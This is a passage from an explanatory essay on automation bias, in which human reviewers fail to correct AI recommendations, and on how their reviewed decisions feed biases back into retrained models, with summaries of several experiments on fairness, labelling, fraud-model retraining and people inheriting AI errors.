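Eliminating automation bias would prevent 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases in the top row but only 6 in the bottom row, where reviewers would make few corrections even without the bias.

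A reviewer checks a recommendation against his own judgement, so he is poor at catching errors he shares with the model. If he distrusts handwritten receipts, a recommendation to reject such a claim looks right to him, and more time with the file will not change his mind. A second reviewer with the same misconception would leave the 8% unchanged, whereas one with separate mistakes could cut 2% to 0.4%. Shared errors also keep the override rate down to 1.4%, although the model is wrong in 10% of cases.

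### What the next model learns

The insurer may later retrain its model on the reviewed decisions. Suppose the current model always rejects valid claims with handwritten receipts and makes no other errors, and the next model will recommend whatever reviewers usually decided on such claims. Reviewers again fail to make 30% of the corrections they would otherwise make.

| Claims reviewers would pay unaided | Claims they pay after seeing "reject" | What the next model recommends |
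|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | Pay them all |
| 60% | 42% | Reject them all |
| 20% | 14% | Reject them all |

In the middle row, reviewers working unaided decide most of these claims correctly, and a model trained on those decisions would pay them all. Automation bias reduces the correct decisions to a minority, so the new model repeats the old model's error. In the top row, reviewers still make enough corrections for retraining to remove the error. Whether retraining helps therefore depends on how many corrections reach the training data for each kind of case.

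Some links in this loop have appeared in working institutions. St George's built a program to match its selectors' gradings, and the Dane County trial measured how a recommendation changed judges' real decisions. The evidence on the other links comes from laboratory tasks and simulations.

### A model's fairness may not survive review

Reviewers can also bring back a bias that the model does not have. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analysed a decision-maker who believes that two groups differ more than they do. She sees a prediction and revises her beliefs by Bayesian updating. Leaving group membership out of the model would ensure equal treatment of people who were otherwise alike if an organisation applied the predictions automatically, but it may not do so when a human makes the decision.

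In their simplest example, the two groups are the same size and she is equally unsure about each. The expected gap between her decisions for the two groups is then:

group left out of the prediction: δ

group included in the prediction: (1 − w) × δ + w × Δ

She initially believed the gap was δ, and the true gap is Δ. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the data should count relative to her initial belief, and it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

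For instance, 10% of claims are fraudulent in both of an insurer's districts, but a reviewer believes the rates are 10% in the north and 20% in the south. A model that ignores district shows her 10% for every claim. She concludes that she had overestimated fraud overall and lowers her figures to 5% and 15%. The ten-point gap remains because the model's output gives her no information about differences between districts. A model that includes district shows her 10% for each, and the gap disappears if those figures are based on enough data.

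Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a maths test, given each person's age, gender and education and the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants expected men to do better on average, although women had done better. When the average was specific to the person's gender, the difference between the estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

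Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary. Participants misjudged how age and education related to scores for each gender, but did not seem to rate women below men with similar profiles. The remedy also assumes that bias is a mistaken belief the reviewer is willing to revise, so it would not help with a reviewer who knows the true figures and still treats one group more harshly. But the result means that an audit of the model alone could find equal treatment and miss a gap in the final decisions, which the next model would learn from.

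### Which corrections reach the data

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied people correcting suggested labels, a common way to produce training data. This is the 2,784-participant experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure supplied with each table was correct. The researchers told them the figures came from an AI but had prepared them by hand. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

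Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the suggested one. The extra work discouraged both useful and needless corrections, so this group accepted more wrong figures than the other half did but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

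When a reviewer misses an error, the label repeats the AI's suggestion, so missed errors all push the next model towards the old one's mistakes. Needless corrections are less likely to follow a pattern. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected suggestions than when they labelled from scratch.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type.

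| Error in the suggested figure | Caught by participants |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| Contrary to the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

A model that learned the majority verdict on each type would drop the errors in the first two rows and keep those in the last, which participants could recognise only if they understood the rules. Reviewers could also introduce errors by rejecting correct figures. One table came with a correct figure that only someone with specialist knowledge would recognise as correct, and just 21% of participants accepted it.

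A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, nor did seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that disagreeing takes no extra work. They had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how many mistakes the suggestions caused, and they did not train a model on the results.

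### Retraining on blocked applications

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated the retraining step using more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They say it is common to count blocked applications as frauds when training the next model, although their true outcomes are unknown.

In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model wrongly blocks 5% of the 9,900 genuine applications, and the bank records those 495 as frauds. It also records all 100 real frauds, because the ones the model misses come to light later. Of the 595 applications labelled as fraud, 83% are genuine.

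The bank then chooses a threshold at which the next model seems to block 5% of genuine applicants, but its records no longer count the 495 as genuine. If the new model blocks 80% of applications like the 595, it blocks about 396 genuine ones, plus 5% of the 9,405 that the bank still records as genuine. It therefore blocks almost 9% of genuine applicants, while the bank's records show 5%.

Pombal and colleagues repeated this process over four monthly steps. They report that the rate at which the model wrongly blocked genuine applicants roughly tripled, and that for older applicants it rose from 8% to 30%. The paper gives 15% at both the first and last steps for younger applicants, which contradicts the reported tripling and is probably a misprint. When the researchers set separate thresholds to equalise the recorded rates for the two age groups, the gap between the real rates still tended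 to widen. Discarding older training data brought the recorded and real rates closer together but seemed to increase the disparity between the groups.

Pombal and colleagues' simulation had no human reviewers, so it resembles a queue where people confirm every block. Real reviewers would release some genuine applicants, and each release would add a correct label to the training data. The simulation's figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a reviewed system. But reviewers who share the model's errors will release few of the applicants it wrongly blocks.

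### Errors that remain when the AI is off

Reviewers can also feed the model's errors back into its training data if they learn to make the same mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people learn an AI's mistakes, using a simple task in which they classified images of tissue for an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells of two colours, and the patient had the disease if one particular colour was in the majority. A fictitious AI classified 50 of 60 images correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

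In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images, compared with 6% for people working alone. Everyone then classified 25 more images without the AI. People who had used it still got 18% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 5% for the others. Five of the new images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for the others.

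A further experiment changed the order of the two stages.

| | First stage: 40/60 images wrong | Second stage: 40/60 images wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Practicing without the AI did not protect people from its errors when they began to use it. Those who started with the AI hardly improved when they then worked without it, although 81% of all participants said they had noticed it made mistakes.

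Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking closely at the images again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The images with equal numbers of cells favour the second explanation, because inattention alone would not push people's answers in the AI's direction. The Polish endoscopists also did worse without AI, but the study of them did not show whether they repeated the software's particular mistakes.

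In the experiment with 199 people, the AI's estimated harm is therefore 17 percentage points when AI users are compared with and without the AI, but 29 points when they are compared with people who had never used it. For the same reason, reviewers who have worked with a model for years may make a poor reference panel, even if they cannot see its recommendations.

The unaided stage came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments do not show whether the influence lasts for days or months, although Vicente and Matute describe it as long-term. The participants were students and online volunteers who had learned the task minutes earlier. A professional with years of experience may be less ready to adopt a new rule, but would also see far more than 60 recommendations.

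### Warning people in advance

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used much the same task to test whether a short message could prevent this. In one experiment, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In two later experiments, online volunteers saw either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes or no warning. The table shows errors on the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

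| What participants were told | Errors with the AI | Errors after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |

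Experiment 3 also had a group that never used the AI. That group made errors on 4% of these images in the first stage and 6% in the second.

Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In experiment 1, the only messages that differed significantly were "20% are wrong" and no information, and only in the later part of the assisted stage. "20% are wrong" and "80% are correct" did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little support to the advice to state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate.

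Experiment 3 repeated experiment 2 with a larger sample, but the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still reduced the errors people made afterwards, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups, with error rates of 15% and 24%, did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the warning may have helped, but this experiment alone does not establish that it did.

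The participants' estimates suggest why a general warning has limited effect. In experiment 3, both groups with the AI estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They knew roughly how often it failed and still followed it on the images where it always failed. A message identifying those images might have helped more, but none of the experiments tested one. To write such a message, an organisation would first have to find the model's systematic errors, for example with a random audit. Warnings could also make people reject correct recommendations. These experiments were unlikely to reveal that effect, because participants rarely got most of the images wrong.

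### From people to a model and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that combined several of these steps. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

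To find out why the network exaggerated the bias, they trained it again on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" answers from the network |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 1 point |
| True answers, with 3% changed to add bias | 97% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random answers, with a 3-point bias | 50% | 50 points |

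With random labels, the faces gave no clue to the answer, so the network did best by always choosing the slightly more common label. Random errors, which often cancel out in training, here made the network depend more on a small systematic error. The network trained on people's answers was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people themselves, but it was five times as biased as they were. An insurer that checked only accuracy would have considered the network an improvement.

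New participants then worked with that network. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, participants switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also changed, which matters more for the loop. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the network to 56.3% while they worked with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its general tendency.

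People who worked with a human partner's answers did not become more biased. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the participants' bias grew, but by less than when they knew the source was an AI. Both the network's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI seem to contribute. The bias came from the training labels. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

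They describe a snowball effect in which small errors grow into much larger ones, but their experiment ran the loop only once. They did not train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. The participants also saw the faces for only half a second, which gave them little evidence with which to resist a suggestion. Unlike the participants, a claims reviewer has a file to read, and some of his organisation's mistakes will eventually come back as complaints, appeals or proven frauds.
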